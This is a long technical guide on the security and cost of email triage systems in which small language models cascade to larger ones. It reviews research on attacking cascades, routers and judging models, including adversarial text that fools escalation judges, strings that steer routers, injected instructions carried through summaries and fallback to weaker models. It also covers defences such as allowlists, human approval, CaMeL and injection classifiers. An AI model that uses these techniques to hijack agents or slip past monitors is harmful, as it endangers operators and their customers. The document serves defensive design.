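*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to be more accurate when they report higher confidence. But the models it tested, which were not specifically small ones, reported 88% confidence on average and became more overconfident as questions got harder. On an easy version of one test they were underconfident, reporting 80.5% confidence while answering 92.0% of questions correctly. A cascade that relied on such confidence scores would escalate too many easy emails and too few hard ones.

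The models also tended to round their stated confidence to the nearest 5%, which makes it hard to control the share of emails that gets escalated. If thousands of emails have a stated confidence of exactly 90%, raising the threshold from 90% to 91% escalates all of them.

There is less evidence on small models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes their calibration across model families and tasks as uncharted, and tests eleven such models. It also proves that correcting a model's stated confidence afterwards does not improve the operator's choice of which emails to escalate if the correction keeps the emails in the same order. For example, software can convert a stated 95% into a more realistic 85%, but the same emails still have the lowest confidence.

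*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small models can be badly overconfident. It measures confidence by the probability a model assigns to its answer, which software can read without asking the model. On one set of questions about images, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B gave its answers an average probability of 87%. A cascade that passed the least certain tenth of those questions to a larger Gemma model got only 40% right. Gemma 4 E2B alone could therefore have got at most about half the questions right, even if it would have answered all the escalated ones correctly.

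### Why the small model is the one to attack

In a cascade, the small model reads every message first, so an attacker may never have to defeat the large one. Suppose a malicious email hijacks the small model 3.8% of the time and the large model 3.1% of the time, roughly the single-attempt rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. If a hijacked small model never escalates, and a tenth of malicious emails reach the large model for other reasons, the overall success rate is

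3.8% + 10% × 3.1% ≈ 4.1%

That is slightly worse than either model alone, because some attacks reach both models and can succeed against either. The calculation assumes that both models have the same permissions.

The operator also cannot rely on a hijacked model to output a low confidence score. The score is part of the model's output, so an attacker who controls the label can probably control the score too.

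A separate model can judge the answer instead, as in FrugalGPT, but attackers can target that model too. Sun and colleagues used automated search to find text they could add to an input so that the small model would answer wrongly and the judging model would accept the answer. They tested the attack on tasks that included sorting news articles and headlines. The table shows the results for one cascade whose internal workings the attackers knew.

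| Share of correct decisions | Original text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Large model alone | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Judging model, on whether to escalate | 86.5% | 18.0% |
| Whole cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% |

With the added text, the large model would still have been right 63% of the time, but wrong answers rarely reached it for correction. The judging model did far worse than chance, mostly accepting wrong answers and escalating right ones.

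Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is normally less accurate than its large model even without an attack. The difference between their error rates is

share of items the small model keeps × (small model's error rate on those items − large model's error rate on the same items)

They expect the bracketed term to be positive in practice, but in the table it is negative for the original text because the cascade beat the large model by two percentage points. A cascade can therefore improve accuracy on unaltered text and still be much easier to attack.

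The attack was weaker when the attackers didn't know which models the cascade used. Text developed on one cascade cut the accuracy of another, made of hosted models, from 93.5% to 76.0%. The large model's accuracy would have fallen from 94.5% to 87.0% if it had been used alone. The cascade's bill also fell by 15%, because fewer items reached the large model. Sun and colleagues advise operators to watch for abnormal escalation patterns. That has to include unexplained drops in escalation, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement.

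Filters gave limited protection. The strictest one stopped 76% to 81% of the attacks but also interfered with 46% of harmless inputs, which would be about 23,000 emails a day at the example company. A gentler filter affected 6.5% of harmless inputs and stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

These experiments are good evidence that outsiders can defeat the decision to escalate. But they measured wrong answers, not stolen files or forwarded mail, so they don't show how often an email agent would be hijacked.

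### Steering a router

A router chooses a model before there is an answer to judge, so an attacker has to change how hard the item looks. Shafran and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings of text that would make any question look difficult. They tested the strings on RouteLLM's four routers, with the thresholds set to send about half of the questions to the large model. When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the strings diverted between 73% and 100% of the other questions to the large model. Strings developed on one router often worked on another, although the rate fell to 20% or less for some pairs of routers.

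The researchers then tried 40 of the strings on three commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Questions normally sent to the stronger model | Share of the others that the strings moved up | Cost of all 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | rose from $0.13 to about $0.22 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | all of them with 9 strings, none with the rest | rose from $0.03 to $0.25 with the strings that worked |

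NotDiamond resisted best, but it already sent most questions to the stronger model, so few were left for an attack to redirect. The tests date from 2024, and the services have probably changed since.

Simply telling the router that a question was complex did not work well. These routers score text and are not trained to follow instructions in it, which protects them against ordinary prompt injection. A cascade that asks the small model for its confidence lacks this protection.

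The optimised strings looked like gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text could catch them. For one router, the filter flagged 97% of the altered questions and 3% of the normal ones. When the researchers searched for strings that read more naturally, the same filter caught none of them.

Zhang and colleagues later tested whether attackers could also push questions down to the weaker model, and found this harder. On maths problems, attackers who could see the routers' scores moved 86% to 99% of eligible questions up, but 10% to 95% down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text tends to make a question look more complicated, which hinders attackers trying to make it look simple. The router that best resisted upward attacks was the most vulnerable to downward ones, so an operator should test both directions.

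For an email agent, the downward attack is often more dangerous because it keeps a malicious message away from the model more likely to resist it. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that people added a short request for speed to a harmful question, which led GPT-5's router to pass it to a faster model that was easier to jailbreak. In the researchers' own tests, steering one router towards the weaker model raised the jailbreak success rate from 43% to 73%. A jailbreak comes from the user, so these figures don't apply directly to hijacks by email.

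RerouteGuard proposes a defence of the same name, a detector trained on examples of these attacks. The paper reports that the detector caught every existing attack and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal questions on average. At the example company, 2.5% would be 1,250 emails a day. The detector might also do worse against an attacker who had practised on it, as the filter for unnatural text did.

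Attackers can also use images to trigger escalation. Liu and colleagues found a patterned border that made a small model less confident about almost any image it was added to. Gemma 4 E2B's average confidence fell from 87% to 4% on one set of questions, and the cascade escalated nearly everything. An ordinary instruction to question its answer raised escalation only moderately. The attackers needed access to the small model or one from the same family, which is easy to get when the model is open. This weakness could affect an agent that reads scanned invoices, but not one that reads only text.

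### Running up the bill and filling the queue

A chatbot user may force escalation to a larger model to get a better answer at the operator's expense. A stranger writing to a triage agent gains little that way unless the agent replies, so they are more likely to be trying to raise the operator's costs or delay triage.

If escalation at the example company rose from 10% to 60% of its 50,000 daily emails, the daily bill would rise from $60 to $260. An outsider can't alter other people's mail, so they would have to send extra emails to raise the bill. Each email that reaches both models costs the company $0.0084, so adding about $200 takes nearly 24,000 emails, almost half the normal daily volume. Far fewer are needed if the emails are long. Unless the operator caps message length, 500 emails of 100,000 tokens each add $200 in large-model charges. A daily spending limit caps the remaining cost.

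The delay can be a bigger problem than the token bill. The company receives about 35 emails a minute and normally escalates 3.5 of them. Suppose its rate limit lets the large model handle ten a minute. If the small model escalates 60%, about 21 emails join the queue each minute and ten leave it. After an hour, roughly 650 are waiting. If the queue runs in order of arrival, a customer who then reports a failed payment page waits about 65 minutes.

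People are easier to overwhelm than a larger model. If an employee needs one minute per escalated email, the normal 5,000 a day take 83 hours of work, and 30,000 would take 500 hours. A company that escalates to people has to keep the share of emails it escalates far below 10%.

Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose questions reach the large model unusually often. An email sender can evade a limit on each address by using many addresses. The company could instead set one combined limit for all unknown senders and reserve part of the large model's capacity for existing customers. Genuine new customers may then wait longer during an attack.

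### Summaries passed upward

Some systems give the large model a summary of the email to save tokens. The small model writes that summary after reading the stranger's text, so an injected instruction can survive in it. The stranger might write, for example, that the finance department has already approved a refund. If the small model repeats this as fact, the summary can mislead the large model just as a hijacked summary misleads a person. The large model also doesn't see evidence that might have exposed the lie, such as the sender's address or the odd wording of the original.

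The harness can avoid this by passing the large model the original email, marked as untrusted, and only a label and a confidence figure from the small model. The large model then has to read the whole email, but the $400 daily cost in the example already includes that. The email itself can still mislead the large model.

In *Triaging Gmail with Claude Subagents*, Poehnelt, a software engineer at Google, describes a personal project that mostly follows this approach. Its coordinating agent mainly passes message identifiers to the other agents, which fetch the emails themselves. Poehnelt made this change to keep the coordinator's context short, but it also leaves fewer agents depending on another model's account of a message.

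His system also reverses the usual cascade. Claude Sonnet, from Anthropic's middle tier, checks each email separately for phishing and other deception, and the smaller Haiku summarises only the emails that pass. The security check used 17% of the tokens, while the other four specialised agents together used 10%, so this order gives up much of the saving from a small model.

Poehnelt points out a weakness in his own project. The coordinator's prompt says to run the security check first, but nothing in the software enforces that order. An operator who adopts this design should set the order in ordinary code, where an email can't change it.

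### Fallback to a weaker model

An email may also go to a different model from the one the operator chose. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) explains that OpenClaw considers a provider's availability when it selects a model. This keeps an agent working through an outage, but if the replacement is weaker, the agent becomes easier to hijack while its operators are busy with the outage. For example, a switch from Sol to Luna would more than double the rate at which attacks succeed within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark.

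An attacker could cause the switch by flooding the large model's queue and then sending the malicious email. A refusal can also cause it. If the large model declines to process an email because it contains an attack, and the harness automatically retries with another model, the system discards a correct decision and gives the attacker another attempt.

Such a change can be hard to notice. When Shafran and colleagues tested a fourth commercial router, Martian, in November 2024, it appeared to ignore the models they had specified and send everything to the same one. Its responses didn't name the model, and they inferred this because the answers were identical whatever they selected.

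The operator should log which model handled each email and specify which replacement models are acceptable. For mail that can trigger a payment or release a file, the harness can hold the message until the chosen model is available. The harness should send refusals to a person.

### Escalation by fixed rules

Most of these attacks work because a model reads the attacker's text before deciding whether to escalate. A fixed rule can use facts that the text doesn't control, such as the action the agent has requested or, less reliably, who sent the message.

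A rule based on the sender might escalate all mail from addresses the company has never dealt with. If that were 30% of the mail, the daily cost would be $140. The rule would miss attacks sent from existing contacts' hijacked accounts, and it would need the mail server to confirm that the sender's address is genuine.

Escalating based on the requested action is cheaper. The small model labels and archives mail by itself, but the harness passes any request to send a reply, open a file or issue a refund to the large model. If 1,000 emails a day lead to such a request, the large model costs $8 a day and the whole system $28. An attacker can't prevent escalation by getting the small model to report high confidence, because the rule doesn't use confidence.

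Ge tested a related design, in which a separate model checks each proposed tool call against the agent's original task and allows or blocks it. This judge doesn't need to read the whole email, although some of the attacker's words may reach it in the fields of the tool call. A cascade of two inexpensive judges, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters followed by GPT-4o-mini, blocked about 92% of malicious calls and 1.9% to 6.7% of legitimate ones. The best single local judge blocked 98% of malicious calls but 10% to 20% of legitimate ones.

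If ten of the company's 1,000 daily requests were malicious, the cascade would stop about nine of them and wrongly block 19 to 66 others, few enough for a person to review. Ge wrote the test cases and assumed that attackers don't know the judge or adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably get more malicious requests through.

Requiring escalation for certain actions doesn't catch a complaint that the small model wrongly archives, because archiving isn't one of those actions. For $4 a day, the company could also send the large model 1% of its mail, chosen at random regardless of content. Comparing the two models' labels on those 500 emails would give a running estimate of how often they disagree. However, any particular archived complaint would have only a 1% chance of being checked again.

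## How to limit the harm when a small model stays in place

Routers, rules and random checks control which emails a larger model sees, but in most of these systems a small model still reads every message. OpenClaw and some security practitioners disagree on whether this is acceptable.

### Two positions on the choice of model

As of September 2026, OpenClaw tells operators not to use small or old models for agents that have tools or read untrusted inboxes. It recommends the best tier of the latest generation instead.

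The best argument for this advice is that a model that resists malicious instructions also protects against security gaps the operator doesn't know about. Cline had restricted what its triage agent could change but overlooked the shared cache, so its best chance of stopping the attack was for the model to ignore the stranger's instruction. Changing the model is also easier than redesigning permissions, which takes engineering work.

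OpenClaw cites the public competition, in which Anthropic's cheaper models did worse than its large one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model, did worst.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to hijack an email assistant. For a later revision, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in the contest. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2, an older, full-sized model. Nobody refined the attacks after they failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better against both models.

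The opposing position is to "assume breach", which means planning for an attacker to take control of the model. A 2026 SC Media article from the security company Sophos compares this to how companies stopped expecting to block all malware and began limiting what it could reach. No tested model resists every attack, and outsiders can send as many emails as they like. Ordinary code that blocks the agent from sending a file works however persuasive the email is, and it keeps working when the operator changes models. But tight limits make an agent less useful, and the article acknowledges that some trial projects have failed for this reason.

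The two positions have a lot in common. OpenClaw also calls for limits enforced in software wherever a hijack could do unacceptable damage. For operators who must use a small model, it recommends read-only tools, isolation from the rest of the machine, minimal file access and strict allowlists, which together come close to an assume-breach design.

They still disagree on whether a small model with almost no permissions should be allowed to read mail from strangers. OpenClaw's warning is less convincing for a model that can only choose a label than for an assistant that can run commands.

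### A reader that can only return a label

OpenClaw suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted content and pass a summary to the main agent, but the summary can still contain an injected instruction.

Restricting the model's output to a fixed set of labels greatly limits what an attacker can do through it. If the harness accepts only four labels, the model can pass at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information per email to the rest of the system. An attacker with complete control of the model can choose only the label.

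If this restriction cuts the small model's output from 100 tokens per email to 5, the example company's daily output bill falls from $5 to $0.25. But the company loses the brief reason for each label, which would have helped employees find mistakes.

An operator can test the restriction without attacking the model. They can replace the model's answer with arbitrary text, including tool calls, and confirm that the harness rejects it.

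The reader agent must also have no other way to pass text on. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each message its own session, but the agent keeps its tools and file access. OpenClaw's agents can also message one another by default, so an operator who sets up a separate reader agent has to restrict that too.

### Reading only headers and subject lines

In the newsletter *Inbox Triage*, OpenClaw Academy recommends showing a triage agent only the sender, subject, date and a short preview. It argues that a subject line and sender address offer "almost no injection surface" because they are too short to hold a meaningful instruction.

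The Cline case contradicts this, since an issue title alone made the agent install a package containing the rest of the attack. Some teams in the LLMail-Inject contest also put their instructions in the subject line and made the body look like ordinary mail.

Reading only the headers leaves less room for an elaborate deception, and at 150 tokens per email it would cut the example company's input bill from $15 a day to $1.50. But the agent would miss an outage report in an email titled "Question about my order". Headers-only triage is a reasonable way to save money where subject lines are informative, though the agent's permissions still need to be as narrow as if it read whole emails.

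### Read-only access and recipient lists

A recipient allowlist is a list of addresses the agent may write to. The model proposes a recipient, and ordinary code rejects any address that isn't on the list. Nylas says this check takes less than a millisecond and that injected text can't override it. Nylas also suggests capping the number of messages, for example at 50 an hour, to stop an agent stuck in a loop.

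Nylas estimates, without giving data, that most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses. A company that answers customers has a harder time restricting recipients, because it doesn't know them in advance. It could let the agent reply only to the address that sent the email. This would prevent the agent from forwarding files to a third party, but an attacker who wrote the email could still receive them. The rule therefore protects private data only if the agent can't read data belonging to anyone but the sender.

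An allowlist of recipients doesn't control what a message says, so a hijacked agent could still send an approved colleague a false request to change a supplier's bank details.

A stricter option is to give the agent no tool for sending mail, so it can only write drafts and a person sends them. Nylas estimates that 80% of useful email work doesn't require the ability to send, though it doesn't explain how it got that figure.

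An agent with read-only access can still leak data through the address of an image, as EchoLeak showed, so operators also need to block images, links and web requests that the agent can influence. SC Media describes a design in which the agent only chooses a tool and fills in permitted fields, while a separate program holds the password and contacts a fixed address. SC Media found no single project that provides all of this, so a company would have to build part of it.

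Poehnelt gives each agent in his Gmail project narrow permissions, and a script checks every command against that agent's list. The agent that looks for phishing can run only three commands, and the agent that applies labels can't read the body of an email. An attacker who hijacks either one can therefore do little.

### Human approval

With an approval step, the harness holds an action until a person confirms it, a safeguard that Summer Yue's setup lacked.

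Having an employee approve each action can stop a harmful email or payment whatever the model has done, but it is expensive. If 1,000 emails a day lead to a reply, refund or file request, and an employee who costs $30 an hour spends a minute on each, approval costs $500 a day. That is more than the $380 the company saves by using a small model, although the same employees might otherwise have to write the replies.

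The company can require approval only for riskier actions. Nylas puts these at roughly 5% to 10% of the total, again without a source. At 1,000 requests a day, that would mean 50 to 100 approvals, costing $25 to $50.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests can create an illusion of oversight, but it treats this as an open question and gives no measurements. The harness can make careful review easier by showing the original email, the exact recipient and any attachments beside the draft. It should take these from the mail system, because a hijacked model could misreport them.

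OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that an agent that needs permission to send a message may already have read sensitive records and could disclose them some other way. Limits on what an agent can send therefore have to be combined with limits on what it can read.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

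- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act alone, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

In Meta's example, an attacker tries to make an email agent forward someone's private mail. The operator could accept mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or keep the agent away from private data, which removes B. Or they could restrict C by letting the agent send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

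A triage agent for a public email address has to read messages from strangers, so the operator has to withhold either its access to private data or its ability to act without approval. An agent that labels one email at a time doesn't need access to other private data. One that drafts replies from customer records does, so a person should send the replies.

The rule uses no extra tokens, but it removes functions that users may want. Meta supports it with reasoning and examples but reports no experiment. The company says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of a hijack, such as false information in an answer. The rule is also hard to apply to background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective, such as an agent that reads 50,000 emails a day.

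The operator can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Copilot appeared to lack C until researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Cline's triage agent appeared to lack B because its only route to the publishing credentials was indirect.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can request tool calls, but it never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model with no tools reads that content and returns values, such as a name or an address, to ordinary software, which stores them for use in the plan.

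*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for Bob's email address in a channel's messages and sends him a note about a meeting. The privileged model writes the plan before anything reads the messages, so an injected instruction can't add a step. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the agent would then send the note to the attacker while following the correct, unaltered plan.

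CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness:

1. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it.
3. Before each tool call, policies written in ordinary code inspect these records and allow or refuse the call.

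In Bob's case, a policy can block sending anything to an address found in untrusted messages. It would also block genuine addresses found there, so the operator might need a trusted address book or a person to confirm them.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But CaMeL doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true, so an attacker can still cause a wrong label or a misleading summary if the policies permit it.

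Nikolaou and colleagues identify other limits. CaMeL checks a policy only when the agent is about to call a tool, so a forbidden plan may fail after most of the work is done. Its policies also can't naturally express that something must happen eventually. An email company might want the rule

Always(urgent ⇒ Eventually(shown to a person))

which means that every email labelled urgent must reach a person at some point. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of all its possible steps and checks such rules before any tool runs. It can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't help if the reader labels an outage report as noise, since the rule covers only emails labelled urgent.

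A triage agent does the same job for every email, so the operator can write the plan once as ordinary code and leave out the privileged model. The Nylas recipe does this when it archives noise and leaves other messages alone. CaMeL is more useful for an assistant whose user makes varied requests. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent harness had yet adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, so most companies would have to build either one themselves.

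### Injection classifiers and the LLMail-Inject contest

An injection classifier reads an email before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an attack. The classifier may be a small model trained for this purpose or a general language model that acts as a judge.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest tested several such defences on a simulated email assistant. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with a second phase in March and April. The assistant used either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both small models of the time, so the results describe older models. The 839 participants attempted about 462,000 attacks.

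In each attempt, a participant wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. In the hardest scenario, the message had to include a confidential figure from another email. Participants knew in general how each defence worked and learned which stages of their attack had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

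In the first phase, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. About 24,400 emails made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted, and the detectors caught 88% of those emails. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams eventually succeeded. The table shows these results for the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini. Its attempt counts are averages over all scenarios and both models, and include only teams that succeeded.

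| Defence | Teams that got through | Average failed attempts before success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the email text as untrusted | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not reported |

Even 506 emails are only about 1% of the example company's daily mail. Teams varied widely around the averages, with some needing thousands of attempts and others very few.

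When the researchers later ran the judge on all first-phase emails that had triggered the sending tool, it caught 99.4%, even though a third of the teams got past it. This is probably because participants had written most of those emails to beat other defences, so the high figure is weak evidence of how well the judge would stop someone who targets it.

The text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of attacks in the first phase and 43% to 49% in the second. Many attacks are hard to tell from real mail because they read like ordinary requests from a colleague. In the second phase, Microsoft strengthened several defences at once, and nobody defeated the full combination protecting GPT-4o-mini. This is a good result for layered defences, but the phase lasted only five weeks.

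The contest's attacks also worked on later models. Without the detectors, they succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its automated attacker tried a text, revised it based on the result and tried again, with no tight limit on computing power. The success rates below therefore reflect many attempts per case.

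| Defence against prompt injection | Success with fixed attacks | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |
| Three injection classifiers: Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | not given | above 90% |
| PIGuard, another classifier | not given | 71% |

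The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers could see a classifier's score after each attempt, which someone emailing a triage agent that doesn't reply can't do. But an attacker who knows that a company uses an open classifier can test attacks on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which seems fair. A company shouldn't grant an agent more permissions because a classifier guards its input.

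Later work has not overturned these findings. In June 2026, GitHub Next tested an experimental filter called Canary on 590 inputs. Canary uses three models that have no tools and can answer only "harmful" or "harmless", and it blocks an input unless at least two answer "harmless". The best combination of cheap models missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 alone missed 3 and also blocked no harmless inputs. The combination used 1.7 times as many tokens as Opus, but each check cost less than half as much at the prices then.

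These results are encouraging for cheap models, but the test used a fixed set of inputs, and nobody adapted the attacks to Canary. Two-thirds of the inputs were software changes rather than messages. A cheaper combination wrongly blocked 3 of the 295 harmless inputs, or 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 500 emails a day at the example company.

Checking every email also reduces the saving from using a small model. Having a second small model read each message adds about $15 a day, three small models add $45, and a large model adds about $300. Poehnelt's security checks used most of his specialised agents' tokens, partly because they ran separately for each email while other work ran in batches.

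### A second model that checks tool calls

A checking model can examine the requested action instead of the email. In a study published in March 2026, Ge compared several such models on 457 malicious and 464 legitimate tool calls in Chinese and English. The ranges in the table cover the two languages.

| Checking model | Malicious calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
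| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 94–96% | 28–29% | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98% | 38% | 0.6–0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 95–97% | 24–34% | 2.0–2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 98–99% | 10–20% | 0.9–1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93–95% | 3–12% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 92–93% | 2–7% | 2.8–3.0 s |

All these small models caught most of the malicious calls, but they differed much more in how often they blocked legitimate ones. In the last row, the second model rechecks only the calls that the first one blocks, which reduces false alarms but lets a few more attacks through.

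The delay is rarely a problem for email, and part of it is avoidable. Limiting Qwen3.5 9B to 10 output tokens instead of 50 cut its typical delay on the Chinese cases from 2.0 to 0.3 seconds, with almost no effect on the share of attacks it blocked.

False alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. If 1% of requested actions are malicious, only 7% to 23% of the actions GPT-4o-mini blocks would be real attacks. Blocked actions should therefore go to a person for review instead of being discarded.

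In a small additional test with 30 examples designed to evade the checker, GPT-4o-mini blocked 50% and the two larger Qwen models blocked 63%. False claims of authority were the hardest to detect.

Triage also makes an agent's actions harder to check. Sending data to an outside server is clearly unrelated to reading a configuration file, but a support agent may be right to send account details to a customer. That depends on whose account it is, which ordinary code can determine more reliably than the checker.

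### The example company's agent, redesigned

Suppose the company first built a single agent on a small model and gave it every permission that seemed useful. The table compares that agent with a safer version.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Each email, plus a search of all earlier mail | One email per session, with no search |
| Output | Any tool call | One of four labels |
| Archiving | Can archive and delete | Code archives noise, and anyone can restore it |
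| Customer records | Can search all of them | Code fetches only the sender's own record |
| Routine replies | Writes freely to any address | Code sends a standard reply to the sender |
| Other replies and refunds | Acts alone | A person approves each one |

About 1,000 emails a day need a reply or other action. The small model rereads each one and chooses a standard reply from a list, or "none". Code checks that the order belongs to the sender's verified address before filling in details such as the delivery date, so an attacker can't get another customer's details by entering that customer's order number.

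For 100 of the 1,000 emails, no standard reply fits. A large model checks these for injected instructions, and in a separate session it drafts an answer using the sender's record. An employee compares the draft with the original email before sending it or approving a refund. If drafting uses 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per email, the daily costs are:

| Part of the system | Daily cost |
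|---|---|
| Small model labels 50,000 emails | $15.25 |
| Small model chooses standard replies | $0.30 |
| Large model checks 100 emails and drafts replies | $2.20 |
| Large model rechecks a random 1% of all mail | $4.00 |
| Employee spends a minute on each of 100 drafts | $50.00 |
| Total | $71.75 |

The redesign costs over three times as much as the original $20, mostly because of the employee, but far less than the $400 for using a large model on everything. Customers with unusual requests wait longer, and standard replies are less personal.

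OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst thing an agent can do before someone else has to make a decision. In the original design, this was sending one customer's files to a stranger or paying a false refund. In the new design, an attacker who hijacks the small model can make it mislabel the attacker's own email or trigger the wrong standard reply.

This can still do some harm. An employee may be more likely to trust a phishing email that the company's own software has marked urgent. Standard replies also give attackers feedback on their attempts. An attacker could send 1,000 unusual requests and create almost 17 hours of extra approval work, so the company needs a daily limit for unknown senders. An email that hijacks the large model could make it write a misleading draft, which the employee might approve.

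A more resistant model would produce fewer wrong labels but might not be worth its price. If each hijack costs $2.50, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol would save about $0.60 for every 15 malicious emails, based on the Gray Swan results. At that rate, attackers would have to send about 9,500 malicious emails a day for the saving to cover the $380 daily price difference between the illustrative models.

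### What to measure before deployment and after each model change

The company can test limits written in ordinary code by pretending the model has been hijacked. Testers send the harness forbidden requests, such as a reply to a third party or a refund without approval, and the harness should refuse all of them. They need to repeat the test when the software or its settings change, but a new model doesn't affect the result.

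Measurements that depend on the model have to be repeated for every new version, prompt or reasoning setting:

- **Missed urgent mail and false alarms.** Employees label a sample of the company's own mail, including old outage reports, because urgent emails are rare in a random sample.
- **Hijacks.** Testers try to obtain each outcome that remains possible, such as a false "urgent" label. They revise their attacks after seeing the results and record the number of attempts.
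- **Unusable answers.** The harness counts how often the model returns something other than a permitted label.
- **Blocked legitimate mail.** Employees review what the large model's injection check rejects and how long those customers wait.

The company should also test the approval step by occasionally adding drafts with known faults to the queue, with sending disabled. If employees approve 10 out of 100, the true rate at which they approve such drafts is probably between 5% and 18%. The company should repeat the test even when the model stays the same, since reviewers may become less careful over time.

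Before switching to a new model, the company can run it alongside the old one for a day without letting it act, which costs about $15 with a small model. If the two models' decisions differ on 2% of the mail, that leaves 1,000 emails to compare, and an employee could read a random 200 of them in a little over three hours.
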